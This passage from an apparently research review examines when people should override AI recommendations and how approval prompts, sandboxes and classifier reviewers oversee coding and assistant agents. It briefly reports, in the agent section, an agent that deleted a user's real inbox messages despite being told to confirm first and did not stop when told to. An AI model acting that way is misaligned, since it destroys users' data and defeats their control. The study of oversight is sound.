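For the example, this gives 0.5 × 0.08 / 0.92, or about 4.3%. The limit shrinks quickly as the recommender improves:

| Reliability | Wrong answers per 1,000 | Break-even f if the person catches half of them | Break-even f if the person catches all of them |
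|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 92% | 80 | 4.3% | 8.7% |
| 95% | 50 | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 10 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

If an AI's recommendations are right 99% of the time, a person who catches half of its mistakes gains five correct answers per 1,000 cases. Wrongly overriding five of the 990 correct recommendations cancels that gain.

These limits assume that all mistakes are equally harmful. If leaving a wrong recommendation in place does ten times as much harm as a needless override, the limit at 92% reliability rises from 4.3% to 43%. Frequent needless overrides may therefore be acceptable before a missile launch but not in a spelling checker.

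With more than two options, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, give a formula that covers this case:

change in accuracy = share of cases overridden × (share of overrides that correct a mistake − share that spoil a right answer)

Suppose a person overrides 10% of recommendations. If 40% of those overrides correct a mistake, 50% spoil a right answer and the other 10% make no difference, accuracy falls by one percentage point. Ma and Zhang studied AI models that override other answers to maths problems, but the same calculation works for people.

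### Why disagreement is weak evidence

If a recommender is usually more accurate than the person using it, disagreement alone isn't a good enough reason to override it. Suppose the person is right 85% of the time, the recommender is right 92% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In a two-way choice, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The recommender alone is right in 13.8% of cases (0.92 × 0.15), and the person alone in 6.8% (0.08 × 0.85), so the recommender is right in about two thirds of their disagreements. To improve on the recommender's accuracy, the person has to override it only when they are unusually sure.

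People don't seem to be this selective. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. People adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it correctly contradicted their own, and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where it contradicted them wrongly.

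The AI correctly contradicted people in 21% of all cases and wrongly in 13%. Per 1,000 cases, people rejected about 139 right AI answers and 104 wrong ones, which left them on average roughly 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the AI alone. In some datasets, however, people with advice did better than the AI.

The remedy depends on whether the person or the AI is more accurate. In one dataset, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87%. They could have been right much more often by accepting more advice. When people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative, they were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. They were already about as willing to accept advice as to reject it, so they mainly needed to get better at telling good advice from bad.

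Telling people how accurate a recommender is may not be enough to stop them from wrongly rejecting its advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were deceptive with the help of a model that was about 90% accurate. They were only 76% accurate, even though the researchers had tried to make the model's accuracy and confidence clear.

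A recommender can still help people who override it too often. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which people who received recommendations predicted more accurately than a control group but did significantly worse than the algorithm. Whether their second-guessing hurt therefore depends on whether they are compared with people working alone or with the algorithm alone.

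Disagreement is even weaker evidence against a recommendation when the person and the AI are relying on the same information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who doesn't realise that an AI has already taken key test results into account, and counts them a second time. If the AI has already made good use of everything the person knows, disagreement is no reason to override its recommendation.

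### Judges who beat the algorithm

People can improve on an algorithm's recommendations if they have relevant information that the algorithm doesn't use. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large American city. An algorithm estimated the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or commit a new crime, and recommended release or detention. The recommendation was advice, because the judge made the decision.

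The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that more lenient judges would not count as less accurate. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have done, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than random.

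Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers estimated this from outcomes under more lenient judges, which they could do because defendants were assigned to judges almost at random. Several estimation methods gave similar results.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar records, so the number of overrides alone is little guide to a judge's skill. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent offence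 while on release.

New evidence also helped the AI models in Ma and Zhang's experiments. Models rarely changed the original answer when they reasoned about a maths problem again, but when they wrote programs to calculate the answer, they corrected more mistakes than they introduced. Ma and Zhang allowed an override only if enough of eight programs agreed on a different answer. Raising the requirement from five programs to six cut new mistakes from 0.67 per 100 cases to zero, while corrections fell only from 2.81 to 2.59. A person could likewise override an AI recommendation only when a separate check supports their doubt.

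### Changing an algorithm's predictions

Letting people change an algorithm's predictions can make the algorithm more popular but the predictions less accurate. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this with 292 people from a participant pool shared by two Zurich universities. The participants' average age was 24, and just over half were students at ETH Zurich.

Participants predicted how 20 American high school students had ranked, from 0 to 100, in a national maths test. They saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background. Before every block of five students, they chose whether to get predictions from a statistical model or from another person. They knew that both sources were off by 15 to 20 points on average. The researchers picked the predictions so that the two sources never differed by more than two points.

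For 108 participants, the prediction they received was final. The other 184 found it already filled in and could submit or change it, which is a form of consent. In this group, 40% of the time, the researchers supplied a prediction from the source the participant had not chosen. Accurate predictions could earn a bonus, but participants got no feedback during the task.

| | Prediction was final | Participants could change it |
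|---|---|---|
| Chose the algorithm over another person | 66% | 73% |
| Average error | 17.4 points | 18.0 points |
| Confidence in the predictions, out of 100 | 41 | 48 |

All three differences are statistically significant (p = 0.01, 0.04 and 0.008), but the loss of accuracy is small, at about 3% of the average error. People who could make changes were more confident in their predictions, even though those predictions were slightly worse.

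Participants also had to choose one of two sources, so the increase in uptake shows only a preference between them. *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020), an earlier review of 118 experiments, found that people accept algorithmic support but dislike giving up their authority completely. The Zurich experiment can't show whether the right to make changes would persuade people who would rather decide alone.

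Participants changed 63% of the predictions, by about 11 points on average. They changed the algorithm's predictions as often as another person's, but by slightly less. They changed the worst predictions, those off by at least 26 points, less often than the others (60% of the time versus 64%) and by less (9.6 points on average versus 11.3).

Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed to act as an "emergency brake". This seems a little harsh, because participants saw only the information the algorithm had already used. A very large error probably meant that a student had done much better or worse than others with a similar profile, and nothing on the screen would have shown that. A fairer test of monitoring would give people extra information, such as a teacher's comments.

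The damage probably came from changes to predictions that were already good. If a prediction is 3 points too low, moving it by 11 points in either direction makes it worse, leaving it 8 points too high or 14 too low. If it is 30 points too low, moving it up by 11 reduces the error by as much as moving it down increases it, so the effects of random changes would cancel out on average.

We can use this to estimate how well people chose which way to change the predictions. Suppose the original errors were spread evenly between 0 and 35 points, which fits both the average error and the 26-point cutoff for the worst quarter. Changing 63% of the predictions by 11 points in random directions would then add about 1.1 points to the average error. The actual increase was 0.6 points, so people may have done slightly better than random, but the estimate is too rough to be sure.

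### When other people can see the overrides

People may also reject good advice because they worry about how following it looks. Two 2025 papers by David Almog test this idea in separate experiments with different participants. The papers are easy to confuse because they use the same task and AI, and visibility lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points in both.

Participants sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. They gave their own answer first and then saw the AI's, which they knew was right 85% of the time. If the two differed, they could keep their answer or switch.

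Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, recruited 220 Americans through the research platform Prolific. Everyone joined a short video call at the end to learn whether they had won a bonus, which depended only on accuracy and luck. Half knew in advance that the researcher would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The review did not affect their bonus, and they were unlikely to meet the researcher again.

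In the other experiment, Almog (2025, *Barriers to AI Adoption*) hired 450 freelancers on Upwork. A human resources specialist would score them, and the scores influenced who got a better-paid second job. The specialist saw every worker's accuracy and, for two thirds of the workers, how often they had switched. The workers knew the specialist had been told to consider only how accurate they would be in the same task with the same AI.

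| | Switched to the AI's answer, all images | Switched when the AI disagreed | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific, AI use private | 44.0% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Prolific, AI use reviewed | 39.5% | 71.8% | 78.2% |
| Upwork, AI use private | 30.5% | 64.0% | 79.1% |
| Upwork, AI use visible | 26.2% | 56.0% | 76.4% |

All the drops are statistically significant. Every group scored below the 85% they would have achieved by always accepting the AI's answer. Some individuals scored higher than that, but visibility made this less common, reducing the share of freelancers who did so from 24.7% to 18.5%.

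Making their AI use visible made the freelancers override the AI more often, but no better at choosing when to do so. Almog took the workers whose AI use was private and cancelled 14% of their switches to the AI's answer at random. This reduced their average gain from the AI from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, almost exactly the 20.3 points gained by workers whose AI use was visible. The workers with visible AI use may also have spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, without being more accurate.

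For the Prolific experiment, Almog estimates that people replaced AI answers that were right 85% of the time with their own answers, which were right about 25% of the time. The 25% is probably too high, because the 85% covers all images and the AI was less reliable on those where people disagreed with it. People and the AI agreed on about 45% of images. Even if all of those shared answers were right, the AI must have been right in about 73% of the disagreements to reach 85% overall. Using 73% instead of 85%, the same calculation implies that people's own answers were right only about 13% of the time.

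In the Prolific experiment, the review affected only non-white participants. The experiment with freelancers did not show this pattern, so the Prolific result may be specific to that setting or due to chance.

The freelancers had some reason to worry. When some of them returned to score other workers' profiles, they added about one point for each percentage point of accuracy but deducted 0.36 points for each percentage point of AI use, even though they could earn more by favouring whoever would be most accurate. Part of the penalty may be reasonable, because if two workers were equally accurate, the one who switched less often probably needed less help. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good track records did not reduce the effect of visibility.

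Pressure from others can also make people follow recommendations more often. Albright compared bail decisions made with and without algorithmic recommendations and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. The suggested explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame if a decision turns out badly. People may therefore override recommendations less when they expect blame for mistakes, and more when they expect to look dependent on a machine.

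### Does the mode itself cause doubt?

The form of an AI recommendation might affect how much people second-guess it, but the evidence is limited. People can also doubt a recommender because it makes mistakes, because it contradicts them or because others are watching. An experiment has to keep all of these the same to isolate the effect of the form.

Contradiction alone seems to cause much of the doubt. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, when the AI contradicted people, they rejected 80% of its wrong answers, but also 66% of its right ones. The mode may affect how often people notice that they disagree, since under consent they can confirm an answer without forming their own. People could therefore doubt the AI more under advice because they notice more disagreements, even if they find it equally reliable in both modes.

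Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation*, tested whether the level of automation affects trust in a simulated smart home. Participants did small tasks, such as turning on the lights, and then filled in a questionnaire. The home worked at one of four levels:

| What the home did | Closest mode | Average trust score |
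|---|---|---|
| Only carried out commands | Manual | 6.71 |
| Gave information or suggestions | Advice | 5.12 |
| Asked for confirmation before acting | Consent | 6.35 |
| Acted without telling the person, who could not stop it | Full automation | 5.83 |

The researchers also varied how often the home's actions conflicted with the person's, for example by turning off a light the person had just turned on. Trust was lower when conflicts were more frequent (p = 0.04), and their effect depended on the level of automation (p < 0.001).

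People trusted the fully automatic home about as much as the manual one when conflicts were rare or mild, but significantly less when conflicts were frequent (p = 0.03). Trust in the home that required consent did not differ significantly from trust in the manual home, even when conflicts were frequent. This makes sense, because a person who has to confirm each action can refuse an unwanted one. However, the modes therefore also differed in how much trouble a bad decision caused, so the lower trust may be a reaction to the consequences rather than to the mode itself.

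People trusted the suggestion level least whether conflicts were rare or frequent, which resembles the complaints about advice in the drone experiment. Annoyance could explain part of this, since in one version the home repeated a warning about energy use every 30 seconds. The home experiment had no veto level, because nobody could stop or reverse the fully automatic home's actions.

The sample is another weakness. The researchers collected 324 responses but analysed only 128, after removing those that seemed careless or invalid. That is about eight people for each of the 16 combinations of level, conflict and frequency of automation. It is also unclear what a conflict was at the manual level, where the home was supposed to do only what people told it to.

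Halvachi and colleagues used only questionnaires, so their results concern stated trust and may not predict what people do. In the Zurich experiment, participants were more confident in the algorithm's predictions than in the other person's (57 versus 46 out of 100), yet they changed both equally often.

Behaviour can also change while trust stays the same. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) propose a model in which people treat a recommendation as a default they are reluctant to depart from, as when a judge hesitates to overrule a high-risk assessment. If the model is right, moving from advice to consent could reduce overrides even if people doubt the recommender as much as before.

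The direct evidence that advice causes more doubt than consent is therefore mainly comments and a borderline photograph count from the drone experiment, and trust ratings from the simulated-home experiment. Neither experiment reports how many correct recommendations people overrode in each mode, so we can't tell whether any extra doubt pushed them past the break-even rate.

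## Does it help to judge the case before seeing the recommendation?

Judging first keeps a wrong recommendation from influencing a person's first answer, but the person may still change that answer after seeing the recommendation. The protection lasts longer if the first answer is kept separate and a second person settles any disagreement with the AI. In a comparison over ten datasets, this arrangement was more accurate than ordinary advice, but it took more human work and was not reliably more accurate than the AI alone.

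### What the order changes

A recommendation that comes first can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave the AI's estimate an average weight of 0.51, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it. At that weight, an expert who would have said 40 alone but saw an AI estimate of 60 would end up at about 50. The AI's estimate influenced them more under time pressure. Weighting the two estimates equally is often sensible when they are equally good, but it does harm when the AI's estimate is much worse than the expert's.

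Judging first also makes it harder to skip assessing the case. People who must enter their own answer can't simply agree with the AI, as some students did in the bar-sorting experiment, although they can enter a careless guess and wait for the recommendation. Because their answer is on record, they are unlikely to miss a disagreement. However, they must make a second decision, or at least take a second look, on every case.

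People who judge a case first may notice more disagreements with the AI without settling them well. In *Who Goes First?*, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. They seem to have become more attached to their own answers, but no more selective about when to agree with the AI. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 experienced rehabilitation doctors, offers a possible reason: when AI input arrives late, doctors tend to compare it with their own judgement, and senior experts can feel threatened if it contradicts them.

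A recommendation can also come too late to affect the decision. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) covers time-critical medical decisions in which people could answer before the recommendation appeared. In 31 of 102 decisions with a wrong recommendation, they had answered and moved on before seeing it. In another 55, they had already chosen an answer and kept it. They switched answers only three times. Such a delay limits the harm from bad advice, but people who have already moved on also miss good advice.

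### Mock trials with a wrong AI assessment

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, directly tested the order of judgment and recommendation. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain each read three mock criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements, all pointing towards guilt or all towards innocence. A supposed AI system then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

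One group saw the AI's rating first and confirmed or changed it, then gave their own judgement with the rating no longer on the screen. The other group gave their own judgement first, then saw the rating and confirmed or changed it. People could choose a high, medium or low probability of guilt. These are the results for the case in which the AI was wrong:

| | AI rating first (76 people) | Own judgement first (74 people) |
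|---|---|---|
| Own judgement correct | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 34.2% | 43.2% |

The difference in the first row is significant (p < 0.001), but the one in the second row is not (p = 0.256). Among those who judged first, 49 people gave the right answer on their own, and only 32 gave it after seeing the AI's rating. At least 17 people therefore abandoned a correct judgement.

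Only 10 of them, out of 74, accepted the AI's rating, so the other 32 must have chosen "medium". Agudo and colleagues count that as an error, since the witnesses' statements clearly pointed one way. But it is an understandable compromise for someone who suspects that the AI had information the witnesses didn't, and nobody had told participants how accurate the AI was.

In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers judged nine cases, three of which came with a wrong AI rating. This time they judged each case on a scale from 0 (low probability of guilt) to 100 (high). When the witnesses pointed to innocence, the average was 18 for people who had not yet seen the wrong rating and 28 for people who had. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. The wrong rating shifted judgements by about ten points but did not reverse the typical verdict. Once everyone had seen the rating,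 having judged first again made no significant difference. About 31% of those who had judged first got all three wrongly rated cases right, compared with 30% of those who had not.

Seeing the AI first can also help when the AI is right. In the first experiment, 63% of people who had seen its correct ratings judged both of those cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who had not. This advantage disappeared in the second experiment.

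Other experiments have found more benefit in judging first. Agudo and colleagues cite one by Green and Chen in which people estimated the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested again, and were most accurate when they made an estimate both before and after seeing the algorithm's. In another, by Buçinca and colleagues, people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. Those who answered before seeing a wrong AI suggestion did better than those who saw it first, though some still followed it.

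### Reversing a first answer when a robot disagrees

People are especially likely to abandon their first answer when they are unsure of it. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people identify targets in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, each with a symbol marking enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. They answered and rated their confidence, and then a robot agreed or disagreed. They could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

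The robot's opinion was random. It disagreed in half of the 12 trials, whether or not the person was right. Participants did not know this and never learned which answers were correct.

| | Experiment 1 (135 people, in a laboratory) | Experiment 2 (423 people, online) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

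In the first experiment, people would have been right about 72% of the time if they had ignored the robot. When the robot disagreed with a person's first answer, it was right only if that answer was wrong, which was about 28% of the time. People were more likely to change a wrong first answer than a right one. If first answers were as accurate when the robot disagreed as they were overall, people changed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. The averages from the second experiment do not fit this pattern, although the researchers found the same tendency there with their statistical model.

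Changing an answer was more reasonable than it looks from the scores. The marked photographs were gone, so people could not check their memory. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Anyone who believed the robot was better had good reason to switch. In the first experiment, people who changed their answer had also been less confident at the start, averaging 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs.

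This may explain why these people changed their answers much more often than those in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, who mostly kept their own answers. Everyone in the robot experiments judged first, so we can't tell whether they would have followed the robot even more often if it had given its recommendation first.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third party should settle disagreements between the person and the AI. The hybrid confirmation tree is a simple way to do this:

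1. A person and the AI judge the case separately, and neither answer influences the other.
2. If the answers match, that answer is final.
3. If they differ, a second person judges the case without the AI's advice, and that answer is final.

Nobody has to give up their own answer or decide whether to trust the AI. At least one person has also reached each final answer independently, which a click to confirm the AI's recommendation can't guarantee.

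Suppose that people and the AI are each right 80% of the time and that their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 cases:

| First person and AI | Cases | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 640 |
| Only one right | 320 | 256 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 896 |

The second person judges 320 cases and gets 80% of them right, which raises overall accuracy from 80% to 89.6%. This takes 1,320 human judgements. A majority vote among three people, with the third judging only when the first two disagree, would reach the same accuracy but take 2,320.

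In general, if H is the accuracy of the people and A that of the AI:

accuracy = HA + H²(1 − A) + H(1 − H)A

human judgements per case = 2 − [HA + (1 − H)(1 − A)]

The weak point is the last group of cases, where the person and the AI make the same mistake and nobody reviews the case. If they shared 100 mistakes instead of 40, with everything else the same, only 200 cases would go to the second person and accuracy would fall to 86%.

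Berger and colleagues used the same ten datasets to compare the tree with ordinary advice. They tested the tree by pairing the recorded answers of people who had worked without AI, rather than running it live. The tree was more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. In four of the ten, the gain was small or uncertain enough that the true difference could be zero.

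The tree did better because the second person sided with a correct AI in 71% of disagreements, about twice as often as people who received advice. But the second person rejected only 47% of the AI's wrong answers in these disagreements, compared with 80% under advice. Cases that mislead the AI often mislead people too. The tree's advantage therefore depended on the AI being right in most disagreements.

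The comparison is also slightly unfair, because the tree brings in a second person for 20% to 49% of cases and ordinary advice never does. A more informative test would let people with advice pass disputed cases to a colleague too.

Explaining the AI's answer did not usually make advice as accurate as the tree. The tree was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. The three worse results all came from the task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone barely beat chance. A second person who is right half the time settles disagreements no better than chance, so with an AI that is 87% accurate, the formula predicts about 70% accuracy for the tree. People who saw the AI's answer together with its accuracy did about six points better than the tree.

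### Separate judgements in four clinical tasks

*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) tested the same rule in medicine. Doctors and other medical participants looked for knee lesions on MRI scans and spinal fractures on X-rays, classified heart rhythms from electrocardiograms, and assessed bleeding and inflammation in endoscopy videos. As in the ten datasets, the researchers simulated the separate judgements from recorded answers.

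| Share of cases correct | Knee MRI | ECG | Spine X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| AI first, then person | 84% | 82% | – | – |
| Person first, then AI, then final answer | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Separate, with a second person for disagreements | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

Keeping the judgements separate worked best in three of the four tasks, although for X-rays it was not significantly better than judging first. It failed on ECGs, where people alone were barely better than chance.

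More surprisingly, judging first led to worse results than seeing the AI's recommendation first in both tasks that tested the two orders. On the MRI scans, radiologists who judged first did only one point better than they did without any AI, even though the AI was competent. This fits the stubbornness of the veterinary radiologists.

The size of these differences is less certain. The ECG task had only 20 recordings and used different people for each order, so the group that saw the AI first may have been more skilled. The MRI study used the same 14 radiologists for both orders but gave them different scans, so one set may have been easier.

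Cabitza and colleagues also count the human decisions needed per case. Seeing the AI first takes one, and judging first takes two. Separate judgements take one, plus a second whenever the person and the AI disagree, for an average of 1.26 to 1.39 in these tasks. Judging first therefore takes the most decisions, but the count may not match the time spent, because a second look at a familiar scan is probably quicker than a new doctor's first reading.

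### When does the extra judgement pay for itself?

In the ten datasets, the first person and the AI disagreed in about 340 of every 1,000 cases. The second person got roughly 210 of these right, while people with ordinary advice got about 175 right. The 340 extra judgements therefore produced 35 more correct answers, or one for about every ten judgements. If each judgement takes three minutes, avoiding one mistake takes about half an hour, which is little time for a cancer diagnosis but a lot for a book review.

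However, accepting the AI's answer in every disagreement would also have got about 210 right, without a second person. On average, the extra work only recovered what people had lost by rejecting good advice. In an earlier analysis of six datasets, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found that the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a three-person majority vote and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, but was less accurate than the AI alone in all six.

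The formula indicates when the tree can beat the AI. Two people overturn the AI's answer only if both independently contradict it, so the tree helps when two people who agree are more reliable than the AI. If everyone's mistakes are unrelated, this requires:

A / (1 − A) < [H / (1 − H)]²

| Accuracy of people alone | The tree beats the AI if the AI's accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| 51% | 52% |
| 70% | 84% |
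| 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 99% |

This rule correctly predicted whether the tree beat the AI in all four clinical tasks. It was too optimistic for the six datasets because people tended to make the same mistakes as each other and as the AI. The real limits are therefore lower than those in the table, especially when everyone works from the same image or text.

The second person's skill also matters. In five of the ten datasets, Berger and colleagues could rank people by how well they did without AI. With a second person from the best third, the tree beat ordinary advice by 6 to 17 points, depending on the first person's skill. With one from the worst third, it did 1 to 3 points worse. A hospital that can spare a senior doctor for only a third of its cases would gain most by sending that doctor the cases where a junior colleague and the AI disagree.

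## Do approval prompts and interruption work for AI agents?

Approval prompts stop some unwanted actions but let many through. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who were asked to approve every action of a simulated assistant blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond their request. In a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), professional testers refused only 14% of clearly dangerous commands from a coding agent. As people gain experience with such agents, they more often turn the prompts off and interrupt the agent instead, but nobody has measured how many harmful actions they catch that way.

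### Consent and veto over a sequence of actions

An AI agent is a system that acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files, filling in web forms or sending messages. One request can lead to dozens of actions. To fix a failing test in a program, an agent may run the test, read the code, change a file and run the test again. A person could approve or stop each step.

To get consent, an agent shows the person a permission prompt with the command or a description of the action before carrying it out. A person with a veto watches the agent work and can interrupt it or undo reversible actions, such as file edits.

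An approval prompt protects people only if software outside the agent enforces it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

### How current products combine them

Coding agents used to offer a choice between frequent approval prompts and almost none. Several now have a second AI model that reviews actions in the user's place.

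Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, originally asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative in which the agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without review, since the person can check and reverse the edits later. A classifier model reviews most other actions, such as system commands and web requests, and allows or blocks each one. After a block, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the person. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans.

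OpenAI's Codex relies first on a sandbox, an environment that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can reach the internet. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the agent works freely inside the sandbox and needs approval to go beyond it. Either the user or an automatic reviewer can give that approval. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, some requests still go straight to the user, including permission to operate an app on the user's computer.

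Amazon's coding agent Kiro has a similar reviewer for actions that the user's rules don't cover. According to *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026), the reviewer approves routine actions, blocks unsafe ones and prompts the user in uncertain cases.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) summarises three levels of control that OpenAI gave its browser agent, Operator. Users had to confirm actions with real-world consequences before Operator took them, and had to watch it on sensitive sites such as email. Operator declined some high-risk tasks.

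When a second model reviews actions automatically, it gives or withholds consent for most of them. The person keeps a veto and answers the few prompts that the reviewer passes on.

### How often do people refuse?

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Giri and Raina report a similar rate for Kiro, which asked for approval before 15.8% of its actions during one week and received it 97.1% of the time. At those rates, Kiro would interrupt the user about 158 times in 1,000 actions, and the user would refuse about five of the requests.

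As with the drones, frequent agreement alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. That suggests they pay more attention to plans, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and some of those users may only have wanted a revision.

A test with known bad actions is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them but not what for. Anthropic then ran the same commands past auto mode. The totals it published give this breakdown:

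| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' decisions to auto mode would have stopped only six more commands. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5% of those it allowed, so people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands.

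Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers worked in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, so real users might refuse more often.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in data from real use. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These data are harder to interpret because users chose the mode themselves, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

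### An assistant that does more than people asked

Yan's August 2026 experiment used everyday tasks rather than programming. The analysis covers 113 Americans from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the request, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. The sessions took about 11 minutes and had no real consequences.

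One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. Another 44 used an automatic mode, in which an AI model allowed eight necessary actions and referred the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the person. The remaining 35 wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

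| | Approval of each action | Automatic mode | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excessive actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People asked to approve each action let through 94.1% of the necessary ones, compared with 96.9% in the automatic mode. The rate was also high for people who set their own rules. Among the first participants Yan recruited, it was 3.8 percentage points higher with rules than with approval of each action.

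People who approved each action were clearly judging what they saw, since they allowed 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the excessive ones. They did far better than the coding testers, perhaps because they had nothing else to do, saw only 18 prompts and read about each action in plain language. The pilots who approved faulty clearances lacked roughly these conditions.

After adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 points less than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people in the automatic mode, but that difference was not statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.068).

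The rules gave weak protection mainly because people seldom used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Every action that read private information was excessive, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything acceptable, yet only 10 of the 35 people chose it for that category. They could not know this when they wrote the rules, and "ask" must have looked like the cautious choice.

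The 66.8% figure does not show that writing rules made people more willing to approve excessive actions, because the groups saw different sets of prompts. The other two groups saw a prompt for every excessive action, while people with rules saw one only if they had chosen "ask" for that category. Someone who wanted to keep an assistant out of their bank records could choose "never". Their refusals would then not be counted, but approvals from less cautious people who chose "ask" would be.

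This filtering can't explain the whole gap. The rules settled 46 of the 245 excessive actions without a prompt. Even if people would have refused all 46, they would still have approved 133 of the 245, or 54%. Writing the rules may also have made people feel already protected, or thinking about the categories may have changed how they read the prompts. And 19 of the 35 people joined in a later recruitment round that placed everyone in the rules group, so they may have been more permissive from the start.

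The evidence that rules gave less protection is stronger. In the first round, when assignment was random, people with rules blocked 25 points less than people who approved each action. Because that comparison covers the whole arrangement, it can't show which part was responsible.

"Excessive" also meant outside the request, so it included actions people may have wanted. All 31 people with rules who saw a prompt to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it, as did more than 80% of each of the other groups. Excluding that action, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%.

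### From approving to interrupting

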